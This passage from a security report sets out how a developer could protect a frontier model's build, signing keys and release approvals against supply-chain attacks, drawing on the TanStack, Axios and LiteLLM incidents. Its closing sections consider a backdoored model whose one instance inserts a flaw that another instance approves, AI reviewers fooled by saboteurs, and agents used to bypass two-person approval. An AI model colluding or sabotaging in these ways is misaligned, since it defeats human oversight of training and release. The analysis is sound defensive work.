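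The rule also delays urgent security fixes by seven days, so the developer needs a way to make exceptions, which an attacker may try to exploit by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. The rule works only if someone else finds the malware within those seven days. That happened in May because security companies scan new packages automatically, without waiting for a victim to report a problem. The rule would have done little to protect SolarWinds' customers, because that tampering went unnoticed for months.

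Large developers can enforce both rules through an internal mirror, a private store of approved packages that is the only place their machines may download from. If a package turns out to be malicious, the developer can block it at once without waiting for npm to remove it. A mirror needs staff to run it. Anyone who can write to it can poison every build, so it belongs on the access map. A mirror can also keep a malicious package after the public registry has deleted it, so Mistral tells users in its advisory to check their private mirrors and caches.

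### Controlling the build itself

Pinning and waiting don't stop an attacker who is already inside the build system. The developer can run each build on a fresh machine and destroy the machine afterwards, so that malicious code can't persist into the next build. The builds also mustn't share a cache that any of them can poison. SLSA allows a cache at Level 3 only if the output would be identical without it.

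The main drawback is slower builds, because each one has to download and compile things that an earlier build had already prepared. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that after the attack, TanStack turned off its caches and pinned the outside tools in its pipeline to hashes.

The developer can also cut the build off from the network. The system first downloads every input from the mirror and checks its hash, then disconnects the machine and starts the build. Malicious code on a disconnected machine can't send stolen credentials anywhere or fetch further instructions, and a pinned tool can't download anything unpinned. SLSA leaves network isolation out of Level 3 because it would require substantial changes to the platform and to every build. Many builds download something halfway through, and an engineer has to find and remove each of these downloads.

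A build is reproducible if the same inputs always give the same output, bit for bit. Training doesn't have this property, but builds of ordinary programs often can, once engineers remove accidental differences such as the timestamps some compilers write into files. Reproducibility helps against attacks only when a second team builds the same source on separate machines and compares hashes. If an intruder has altered one build system, the hashes will differ.

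SLSA gives several reasons not to rely on such rebuilding alone. If both teams' machines run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker into both. If the source or a dependency is malicious, both teams will build the same malicious program. And a company that keeps its source secret must either show it to outsiders or maintain a second build system, which SLSA calls "likely prohibitively expensive".

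That estimate is for software companies in general. Heron's developer could rebuild only the programs that read or write the weights, such as the training program and the one that serves the finished model. This would still be expensive, but would probably cost much less than training Heron.

### Separating build access

All these controls depend on the people who run the build machines. An engineer who also administers those machines could submit clean code for review, then log in and alter the program while the machine builds it. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes two common forms of this access, in which a build service lets either the project's owner or the on-call engineer log in to a build machine to find faults.

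Heron's developer should therefore divide the work so that the people who write code can't administer the build machines, and the people who administer the machines can't change source code or publish the result.

| Role | Change source code | Administer build machines | Publish programs to the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | After review | No | No |
| Build administrator | No | With a colleague's approval | No |
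| Release program | No | No | Only programs with the expected provenance |

This division is hard to maintain because the instructions for a build are usually files in the same repository as the source. The security company BoostSecurity points out that anyone who can add code to the repository can often change how the system builds it. The developer can prevent this by requiring the build team to approve any change to the build instructions. TanStack announced a similar rule after the attack.

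The rules that the release program applies need the same protection. If one engineer can add a repository to the list of accepted sources, they can build a malicious program there and get it accepted with genuine provenance. SLSA recommends that a second person review changes to such a list.

An author's name on a change is weak evidence of who made it. The TanStack attacker attributed the malicious code to "claude", using an invented address, although Anthropic's model had no part in it. At a developer where AI agents write much of the code, a reviewer could easily believe such a label, so the repository should record which account submitted the change.

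Dividing the work this way reduces the number of accounts worth stealing. Seven TanStack maintainers could publish on npm, and Linsley notes that all seven were equally useful targets for attackers. If only the release program can publish, an attacker who steals a maintainer's password can no longer publish a release directly.

These restrictions make repairs slower. An engineer whose build fails at night can't log in to the machine to see why, and has to wake an administrator, who has to wake a second one. A small project may not have enough people for this. A frontier developer does, but it still has to monitor the administrator who controls the permission settings, because that person could give one account both roles.

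### Testing the arrangement against the attacks

The table shows how each control applies to SolarWinds, to TanStack's release pipeline, and to a developer about to install one of the infected packages, as happened at Mistral.

| Control | SolarWinds | TanStack's pipeline | Infected package arriving at a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to hashes | No help | No help | Blocks it until someone updates |
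| Waiting period | No help | No help | Blocks it |
| Internal mirror | No help | No help | Blocks it, if the mirror enforces the wait |
| Isolated single-use machines | Partial help | Blocks it | Limits the damage to one build |
| No network during builds | No help | Partial help | Stops credentials leaving |
| Independent rebuilding | Exposes it | Exposes it, if customers wait for the comparison | No help |
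| Separated build access | Partial help | No help | Limits further spread |

SolarWinds is the hardest case. Fresh machines would have removed an implant that lived on a single build machine, but the intruders had compromised the platform, which can then infect each fresh machine as it starts. Separated access makes it harder for one administrator, or a thief with one administrator's password, to plant such an implant, but it doesn't stop someone who breaks into the platform through a software flaw. Independent rebuilding is the only control in the table that would reliably have exposed the tampering, and only if the intruders had not also broken into the system doing the rebuild.

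Pinning failed at TanStack because of how the release pipeline used its cache. The pipeline found the cache by a label computed from the project's list of pinned packages, and the attacker put different files under that label without changing the list. Pinning protects a build only if the system recomputes each hash from the files it is about to use.

Cutting network access would have stopped the malicious code from sending packages directly to npm. But the code could still have altered TanStack's packages inside the build and let the normal publishing step release them. That would have worked only if the tests passed. They failed in this attack, but a more skilled attacker could have kept them passing. Isolation is the stronger control here because it keeps the poisoned cache out of the release build. Separated access would not have helped, since the attacker never needed a maintainer's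 account.

Infected packages are the easiest to keep out, provided the rules cover every machine that installs software. At Mistral the compromise started on a developer's device, so a waiting period that applied only to the build system would not have stopped it. Engineers may resent having to install everything on their laptops through the company's mirror, especially when they want to try a newly released tool. The company could let them try such tools on a separate machine that holds no credentials and has no access to Heron's code.

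## Keeping signing keys away from the people and machines that build

Even a careful developer will probably run an infected package eventually. The harm depends on what the infected machine can access, and few things are more valuable to an attacker than a signing key. An attacker who has copied the key can sign files on their own computer long after the developer has cleaned the infected machine.

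### OpenAI's two certificate incidents

On 31 March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's hijacked npm account to publish poisoned versions of Axios, a free library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and that the poisoned versions were available for only a few hours. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, according to The Hacker News.

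During those hours, an automated job in OpenAI's process for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran a poisoned version. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job had access to the signing certificate and notarisation material for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. A certificate links a public key to a company's name, and the matching private key is the secret an attacker would want to steal. Notarisation is a separate step in which Apple scans a signed app and approves it. By default, macOS blocks apps without this approval.

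OpenAI traced the incident to two mistakes in the job's settings. The job referred to an outside tool by a movable label instead of a fixed hash, and it had no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would have kept the poisoned version out.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, based partly on when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the job, and the order of the job's steps. Presumably the malware ran too early to find the certificate, but OpenAI did not publish the details. It treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, checked every app that Apple had notarised under the old certificate, and found nothing unexpected.

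Six weeks later, the TanStack worm reached OpenAI's keys by another route. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the worm went through two employees' devices into code repositories that held signing material for the company's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI did not specify whether the stolen credentials included signing keys, and it found no sign of misuse. After the Axios incident, it had begun enforcing a minimum package age across the company, but the new settings had not yet reached these two devices.

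In both cases, OpenAI delayed revoking the old certificate. In April it set a date of 8 May, which it described as a 30-day window, and in May it set 12 June. Once a certificate is revoked, macOS blocks new downloads and first launches of every app signed with it, including genuine ones, so users needed time to update. The delay would also have given a thief time to use the key. To limit that risk, OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarising anything new under the old certificate, so a fake app would run only if the user overrode the macOS warning. OpenAI also promised to revoke sooner if it saw misuse.

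DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, acted much faster in a case from the same spring. An attacker sent its support staff a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot, then used the resulting access to obtain valid signing certificates through customers' accounts. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, all within 24 hours of discovery. Criminals had already signed malware with some of them, so waiting would have done obvious harm. OpenAI's slower schedule is easier to defend because it had seen no misuse and could fall back on Apple's check.

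### Moving the key out of the build

Better settings would have kept this copy of Axios out of OpenAI's job, but the signing key would still have been exposed to other malware that ran there at the right moment. It is safer if a build job never holds the key. Instead, the job sends a file's hash and a provenance attestation to a separate signing service, which returns a signature.

Suppose the build system has just compiled a new version of Heron's training program. The build platform computes the program's hash and signs an attestation that records the source, the build instructions and the hash. It does this outside the machine that ran the build, so code in the build can't interfere. The job then submits the hash and the attestation to the signing service. The service checks that the job is allowed to make requests, that the platform's signature is valid, and that the attestation contains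 the same hash as the request. It also checks that the source and build platform are the expected ones and that the run succeeded. If every check passes, the service signs the hash and records the request.

Malware inside the build job can still request signatures while it is running. But it can't copy the key, so it can't get anything signed once the developer cuts off its access. The signing service's records show every file signed before then, so the developer can block those files' hashes without replacing the key.

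SLSA's Level 3 already applies this rule to the key that signs provenance. SignPath, which sells a signing service, meets it by storing that key on its own systems. But projects sign the finished product with another key, and Encryption Consulting, also a vendor, notes that Level 3 doesn't require hardware storage or approval by several people for that key. Level 3 therefore doesn't prevent a developer from giving its build job a signing certificate, as OpenAI did.

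A signing service is also an attractive target, because many machines trust its output. SLSA nevertheless recommends using a few shared platforms, on the grounds that securing each one takes expensive manual work.

### Storing the keys and dividing them up

If the signing service keeps its key in an ordinary file, an intruder on that server can copy it. A hardware security module prevents this because it is a tamper-resistant device that generates the key internally and never releases it in readable form. The service sends the device a hash and receives a signature. The model-signing format that Maruseac and colleagues describe can use such devices through PKCS#11, a standard interface. The developer needs at least one backup device holding an encrypted copy, or a hardware fault could leave it unable to sign anything.

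The device protects the key from copying, but anyone who controls the signing service can still sign with it. The device also doesn't help if the key was weak from the start. In October 2026 eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had to revoke eight of its certificates. Keyfactor's *eMudhra CA Key Compromise* reports that their private keys were so weak that an attacker could work them out from the public certificates. A developer should therefore test new public keys for known weaknesses before relying on them.

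Heron's developer also needs separate signing keys for experiments and releases. Engineers want experiments signed many times a day, and a key that many people can use shouldn't be valid for releases.

| Key | Who can request a signature | Which machines accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Any engineer's build job | Test machines with no access to real weights |
| Staging | Build jobs for reviewed code | Machines used for final tests |
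| Release | The release program, after those tests | The training cluster and live servers |

A live server has only the public key for releases, so it rejects a file with a development signature even though the signature is genuine.

The developer should divide the keys by type of file as well. OpenAI's exposed certificate covered four products, so one badly configured job forced users to update all four. If Heron's developer uses separate keys for its applications, training code and weights, and divides each by stage, it has nine keys. Someone who steals the release key for the desktop app can fake the app but can't approve a set of weights. The drawback is that the developer has to store, monitor and replace nine keys, and is more likely to configure one of them wrongly.

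If one administrator controls nine keys, they offer little more protection against that administrator than a single key would. One team should run the hardware, and another should set the rules for which requests the signing service accepts. Neither team should write the code that the service signs or be able to edit the service's records. The access map should include everyone on both teams.

### Splitting a key into five shares

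Threshold signing divides a key into shares, so no single device or custodian has to be trusted with the whole key. A set number of share holders must take part in each signature. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people or machines hold one share each, and any three of them can sign together.

A common method hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 2x + x². The five holders receive its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate its value at zero. For the holders of 10, 15 and 22, the calculation is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. With only two points, many curves remain possible. In real schemes, which use enormous numbers and work with remainders after division, a thief with two shares learns nothing about the key.

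Combining the shares this way would put the whole key on one machine, where malware could copy it. In threshold signing, each holder instead applies their share to the file's hash and sends only the result. Suppose the hash is 100 and applying a share means multiplying the hash by it. The three holders send 1,000, 1,500 and 2,200, and the same calculation gives 3 × 1,000 − 3 × 1,500 + 2,200 = 700. The whole key would also give 7 × 100 = 700, but nobody had to assemble it. Anyone could undo a multiplication and recover the key, so real schemes use operations that nobody knows how to reverse in practice.

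| What happens | Can an attacker sign? | Can the developer sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy two shares | No | Yes |
| Two holders are away | No | Yes |
| Thieves copy two shares while two other holders are away | No | Yes |
| Three holders are away | No | No, until one returns |
| Thieves take two devices that have no backup, and another holder is away | No | No, until the holder returns |
| Thieves copy three shares | Yes | Yes |

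A 4-of-5 scheme would stay secure if three shares were stolen, but it couldn't sign if two holders were absent. A patient thief might still collect enough shares by copying one a year. To prevent this, the holders can periodically switch to shares from a new random curve that has the same value at zero. The key stays the same, but old shares can't be combined with new ones.

The table assumes that each share takes a separate effort to steal. If all five devices have the same software flaw, or one administrator can log in to all of them, a single break-in may yield three shares.

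### Short-lived keys and public logs

Sigstore, a free set of tools and services, lets people and automated jobs sign software without keeping long-lived keys. The signer proves its identity with a token from a service such as GitHub and creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*. The signer signs the file and deletes the private key. A timestamp or an entry in a public log proves that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so others can check the signature years later.

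This removes the kind of secret that OpenAI had to replace twice. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* identifies the theft of long-lived credentials as the root cause of Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm that spread through npm. The log also helps a company spot a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. But someone at the company has to watch the log, and they can see the entry only after the model has been signed.

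Anyone who takes over an identity can sign under it. The blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that if Axios had used identity-based publishing, the malicious release would have carried a valid signature in the maintainer's name, because the attacker was acting as the maintainer. A build job that signs through Sigstore also holds a private key for a few minutes, and malware in the job could sign with it. Heron's servers should therefore accept only signatures made under the signing service's identity, which build jobs can't assume.

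Sigstore's own software can also have flaws. On 3 December 2026 Chainguard described one that let an attacker with a single stolen token sign new files indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a special public key for which one fixed signature was valid for every message, and its handling of timestamps kept the attacker's certificate usable after it expired. Sigstore's maintainers had released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the problem.

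A public log could also reveal that an unreleased model exists. Maruseac and colleagues' format allows private Sigstore installations, but then the developer's administrators run the log and might delete an entry. An outside party can guard against deletions by regularly saving the log's hash, which changes if anyone rewrites past entries.

Threshold signing is the better choice for a few critical signatures, such as the one that releases Heron. One stolen share isn't enough to forge a signature, but the developer has to guard five shares for years and gather three holders for each signing. Sigstore is more practical for signatures that the pipeline needs hundreds of times a day, although a single stolen token may be enough to forge one.

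### Signing a model made of many files

Heron's weights might take up 600 gigabytes, which the developer stores as thirty files, or shards, of 20 gigabytes each. A program computes the hash of every shard and writes it next to the shard's name in a list called a manifest. It does the same for the other files that affect how the model behaves, such as its configuration. The service signs only this manifest, which is a few kilobytes long. To check the model, a server verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes each hash from the files on its disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

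Signing each file separately would be weaker. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that this would let people mix signed files from different versions. Someone could combine shard 7 from an early checkpoint of Heron with the other 29 shards of the finished model. All 30 signatures would be valid, even though nobody had trained or tested the resulting model. A manifest exposes the swap because the hash of shard 7 no longer matches.

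The manifest has to cover every file in the bundle. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings files that developers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs stops the attack, but signing only the weights does not. The check should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest.

Hashing so much data takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and is small by current standards. At that rate, a model a hundred times larger would take about 43 minutes, or under two minutes if thirty machines each hashed one shard. For extremely large models, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, suggests hashing portions of each file separately.

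Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes a model on graphics processors while the model is in the processors' memory, up to 269 times faster than their baseline. When it signs a model, it copies the private key into that memory, which puts the key on a machine that may have trained the model. A developer could use the fast hashing without copying the key, and send only the resulting manifest to the signing service.

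CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Its earlier paper, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), also calls for signing checkpoints during training and verifying them before the next stage uses them. Each conversion of Heron changes the files, so it needs a new manifest and signature.

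Model signing has spread faster than signature checking. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcing those signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual task.

### Replacing a key

A developer should practise replacing its signing keys before one is stolen. If Heron runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can revoke a key within minutes, without waiting for millions of users to update. But no outside company checks the weights as Apple checks apps, so only the developer's servers can reject a false set of weights signed by a thief.

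These servers need an up-to-date list of revoked keys. If they keep loading models when the list is unavailable, an attacker can keep a stolen key working by blocking the download. If they refuse to load any model without the list, a network fault could take Heron offline. One compromise is to accept a recent copy of the list for a few hours, which limits how long either problem can last.

Revocation protects only software that checks for it. In the eMudhra case, browsers soon protected their users, but Endor Labs' *eMudhra CA Compromise* warns that other programs with their own built-in lists of trusted authorities remained exposed. Rotation can also break working checks. After OpenAI changed its Mac certificate, businesses that recognised its apps by the certificate's fingerprint had to update their settings. Those that used its Apple team identifier, which did not change, might not have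 needed to.

Revoking a key also casts doubt on every good file it signed. The developer therefore needs a record of those files so that it can sign them again with the new key. The record needs timestamps from a separate system, because a thief with the old key could otherwise backdate a signature.

The developer may have to replace the signature method itself. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the attack far from breaking the standard, but urged organisations to build systems that can switch methods quickly. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* adds that the attack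 doesn't affect SLH-DSA, a hash-based alternative. With a central signing service, Heron's developer could switch to a new signing method in one place, but every machine that checks signatures would still need an update.

### Valid signatures on tampered files

If a signing service signs whatever it receives, an attacker can get tampered files signed without stealing the key. SolarWinds signed a tampered version of its own program, and keeping the key in hardware or using a 3-of-5 scheme would not have prevented that.

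Checking provenance helps only when the attacker has left a trace, such as TanStack's failed run. Google recommends signing models during training, but says its guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

The holders of a threshold key face the same difficulty. They can't tell from a hash whether the file is clean, so three honest people who see only its 64 characters will approve a bad file as readily as a good one. They need evidence about that exact hash from a source other than the job that submitted it. A second build system can supply a matching hash for the training program, but no second team can supply one for newly trained weights. For weights, the service should therefore require test results that include the same hash, and approval from people who know which version the company meant to release.

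## Requiring more than one person to approve a change

If the signing service needs only one engineer's approval, a dishonest engineer, or anyone who has stolen an engineer's credentials, can release a tampered Heron. The usual remedy is dual authorisation, which requires approval from two people.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines two-person approval in control AC-3(2) of its security catalogue. Under the control, each organisation chooses which commands and actions need approval from two authorised people.

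The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adopts this control, focusing on operations that involve the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. It also requires at least one approver of any operation on the weights to be a SenL-5 custodian. A developer can enforce the rule through a workflow that collects approvals, or by splitting a secret between people, as in threshold signing. Splitting the secret is harder to bypass, because an administrator may be able to switch off a workflow but can't supply a missing share of the secret.

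The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* states the assumption behind dual authorisation, which is that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone. This is plausible for dishonest staff, but it doesn't apply to a thief who has stolen two approvers' passwords and can give both approvals alone.

### Choosing the actions

A second approval takes time, so Heron's developer should require it only where one person could change the model, or hide a change, without anyone noticing.

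| Area | Needs a second person | One person is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Merging code that the main run will use | Small experiments on separate machines |
| Run configuration | Starting the main run or changing its settings | Restarting after a crash with the same settings |
| Data | Adding or replacing a dataset, changing a filter | Testing a filter on a copy |
| Signing keys | Using the release key | Using the development key |
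| Deployment | Releasing new weights, routing rules or system prompts | Taking the model offline |
| Logs | Moving or deleting records | Reading them |
| Approval rules | Any change, including a temporary exception | Nothing |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party approval for deployment, changes to datasets and updates to data filters. For each deployment, they also want a log of who approved it, what tests the developer ran and how the model should behave. A separate NIST control covers the rule on logs, and Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces that control.

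The rule in the last row protects all the others, because otherwise Heron's cluster administrator could switch a rule off, make a change and switch it back on.

Extending dual authorisation to everything in the right-hand column would stall the work. A researcher who tries thirty small experiments in a day can't wait for thirty approvals, and colleagues would soon approve them without reading them. The SL5 draft allows for this by letting AI models write and run experiments without full human review, provided the experiments stay in confined environments with few privileges. Stopping a run should also take only one person, because a faulty run can waste a great deal of computing time while someone looks for a colleague. The ByteDance case shows that a saboteur can abuse that power, so the system should immediately tell the run's owner who stopped it.

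### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM, the library whose release attackers had poisoned in March, had a dual-authorisation rule by the autumn. An authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account that worked only from one device in the office had to approve it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists this rule among several safeguards the company added after the attack.

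The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) recounts the company's root-cause analysis of the October attack. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The team soon noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but nobody had limited what it could do, so the attacker was able to use the owner's rights to run jobs that captured the tokens of two more engineers.

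There was no visible activity for eleven days. In the week of 19 October, the company relaxed its rule to ship bug fixes more often, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker overrode the protection on the release code and made the pipeline fetch its source from an account called Berri-AI instead of the real one, BerriAI. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The attacker may have been waiting for a chance like this, or the timing may be a coincidence.

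According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the pipeline's records, which left investigators with fewer logs. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malicious version 27 minutes after it appeared, and the Python package registry blocked it in under two hours. By then, the malicious version had been downloaded about 49,000 times, according to a count by the security company Wiz cited in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

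LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release. The system had recorded approval from two engineers who had not given it.

The original rule would have made the attack harder, since an attacker can't use a device in an office just by copying a token from a server. The rule might still have failed, because an attacker who could override code protection with the owner's token could perhaps also have changed who was allowed to approve. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived ones, but that alone wouldn't have stopped the October release, because the genuine pipeline signed it. A separate signing service with a fixed list of accepted sources would have rejected Berri-AI, as long as the owner's token couldn't be used to edit the list.

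### Making two approvals independent

Two approvals are independent if no single failure can produce both. LiteLLM's were not, because one token led to the others.

The approvals have to come from different people, not just different accounts. Many engineers have both an ordinary and an administrator account, so a system that only compares usernames will let them approve their own work. The two people should also use different devices, because malware on a shared machine can act for both. Their credentials shouldn't be copies stored on a server. A hardware key that the reviewer has to touch for each approval is much harder for an attacker to use remotely.

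A junior engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager's change, so the system also shouldn't count approvals from people who report to the author. As with the insider-threat programme, this is hardest to arrange for executives. If an executive wants to suspend the rule, the second approval should come from someone they can't dismiss, such as a board member.

Finally, an approval must apply to one exact version. Suppose an engineer gets approval for a harmless change to the program that loads Heron's training data, then adds ten lines before merging it. If the approval covers the proposal in general, nobody reviews those ten lines. The repository should compute a hash of the complete change and show the reviewer the files it covers. The reviewer then signs the hash from their own device. The repository merges the change only if the files still match, so adding even one character cancels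 the approval. The hash should also cover the build instructions, because the LiteLLM attacker changed where the pipeline looked for its source. For a release of Heron, the approvers would sign the hash of its manifest.

The people who manage access shouldn't also manage the logs, because someone who grants themselves a second account could then erase the evidence. NIST requires this separation in another control, described in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*.

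### How often two colluders succeed

Suppose 200 engineers are allowed to review one another's changes, and two of them are colluding. If authors choose their own reviewers, those two can always approve each other's changes.

If the system draws the reviewer at random from the other 199, the chance of drawing the accomplice is 1 in 199, or about 0.5%. The chance that 50 attempts all miss is (198/199)⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the pair has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

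This assumes that honest reviewers reject every malicious change but mistake each one for an ordinary error. If they instead report one in ten of these changes as suspicious, and a single report ends the scheme, the pair's chance of ever succeeding falls to just under 5%.

A patient author can avoid that risk by submitting only honest work until the system draws the accomplice as reviewer, then adding the malicious lines to that change. At ten changes a week, 50 draws take five weeks. The system can prevent this by drawing a new reviewer whenever the author edits the change. That is tiresome for honest authors, who often edit in response to comments, so the developer might require a new draw only for code that can affect the weights.

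Choosing reviewers at random also sends code to people who don't understand it. But if only ten specialists can review a program, an author among them with one accomplice in the group has a 1 in 9 chance of drawing that person on each attempt, and is almost certain to do so within 50 attempts. Requiring two reviewers reduces this risk more than enlarging the group does.

| Rule | People colluding | Chance per attempt | Chance over 50 undetected attempts |
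|---|---|---|---|
| Author chooses one reviewer | 2 | Certain | Certain |
| One drawn from 199 | 2 | 1 in 199 | 22% |
| One drawn from 9 specialists | 2 | 1 in 9 | 99.7% |
| Two drawn from 199 | 2 | None | None |
| Two drawn from 199 | 3 | 1 in 19,701 | 0.25% |

One workable arrangement is to require approval from a specialist who understands the code and a second reviewer whom the system draws from the whole company. Two colluders can't fill all three roles of author, specialist and second reviewer, even if the author chooses the specialist.

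A second approval protects less against stolen credentials when a single failure can expose both approvers' credentials. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of obtaining any particular engineer's credentials, and a release needs two named engineers. If the thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining both is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that half of the 1% comes from a shared failure, such as a break-in at a server that stores both engineers' tokens. The chance of obtaining both is then about 0.5%, or 1 in 200, so the second approval only halves the risk.

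Accepting approval from any two engineers, as LiteLLM did that week, is weaker still. If each of 200 engineers has a 1% chance of having their credentials stolen in a given year, there is about a 60% chance that it happens to at least two of them, even if the thefts are unrelated. One attacker would have to hold two engineers' credentials before either engineer replaced theirs, but releases should still have a short list of named approvers. Everyday code can use approvers drawn at random from a large group.

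### Approving without reading

Reviewers who approve changes without reading them worsen these figures far more than a second traitor would. If an honest reviewer lets through one malicious change in five, a dishonest author with no accomplice succeeds about 20% of the time. That is about forty times the chance that a reviewer picked at random from 199 colleagues is the author's one accomplice.

Public evidence suggests that reviewers often read changes hurriedly. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduces an AI code reviewer, reports customers saying that many changes get "skims rather than deep reads". At Anthropic, the share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. Anthropic sells the tool, and not every comment identifies a real fault, but the rise suggests that its human reviewers had been missing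 problems.

A developer can measure how often reviewers miss malicious changes by occasionally submitting a harmless fake attack and counting how many of them approve it. It can also limit the size of a change, since few people read two thousand lines as carefully as fifty. Software should check the risky details. A tired engineer could miss the extra hyphen in Berri-AI, but a program can display a prominent warning that the source has changed since the last release.

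### Emergencies and rotation

Sometimes there is no time to find a second person. If Heron starts giving the public dangerous instructions at three in the morning, the engineer on duty should be able to take it offline alone and at once. An older version of AC-3(2), reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, exempted cases where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current version replaces this blanket exemption with guidance that organisations consider the risk dual authorisation creates in such cases.

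Many companies handle emergencies with what is often called break-glass access. An engineer gives a reason, and the system grants extra rights for perhaps an hour and alerts several colleagues. Someone else reviews everything the engineer did, ideally the next day. The review can't undo a backdoored release that customers have already used, so the emergency rights should be narrow. They might let one person stop Heron or restore a recent approved version, but not release new weights, delete logs or change the approval rules.

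LiteLLM's exception was meant to speed up bug fixes, but it covered every release for days. The company could have kept the rule and set up a second office device to approve the extra releases.

NIST also suggests rotating the people who give approvals, to make collusion harder. Suppose Heron has ten custodians and the system picks two of them at random each week. There are 45 possible pairs, so two dishonest custodians would be on duty together about once in 45 weeks. They could plan for that week if the developer published the rota in advance, so it is better to pick the pair on the day. With twenty custodians there are 190 pairs, and the dishonest two would be on duty together about once in 190 weeks. But twice as many people would have the most sensitive access, and the developer would have to vet and monitor all of them.

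### When AI writes and reviews the code

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 prospectus for a public share offering that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work rather than write code line by line. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code goes into use without human edits.

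The volume of changes alone strains human review. If reading an engineer's daily output took ten minutes in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take seven and a half hours. BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* describes agents that propose about 20 changes a day to a team that can seriously review about three.

HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic also runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed changes. According to BestHub's summary of Anthropic's analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past Claude.ai incidents before they went live. That is a useful result for accidental bugs, but it is little evidence of how well the reviewer would catch sabotage, because a saboteur would try to fool it.

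Claude's review of code that Claude wrote doesn't count as a second approval under AC-3(2), which requires two authorised individuals. The two instances also aren't independent for security purposes, because they have the same weights. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the model, one instance can insert a flaw and the other can let it pass. The same misleading text in a file could also deceive both. However, a second instance starts without the first one's assumptions, which helps it find ordinary mistakes.

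Reviews are more independent when the models come from different companies. *Code review bottlenecks*, by the software company Assembled, describes a system for approving low-risk changes automatically, in which one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model separately review each change. An attacker would have to fool or subvert both. But both models learned from much of the same public text, so the same poisoned web pages could have influenced them. A frontier developer may also be unwilling to show its training code to a competitor's model. It could instead run another company's open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would probably be less skilled.

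AI agents also let one engineer get around the requirement for a second person. If an engineer tells an agent to write a change and the repository records the agent's account as the author, the engineer can then approve the change as the second party. The repository should treat whoever instructed the agent as the author and require approval from somebody else. Approval from an agent working for the same engineer shouldn't count.

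Anthropic wrote in an amended filing, covered in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), that it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive frontier models on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering changes to its safety policy to keep humans in charge.

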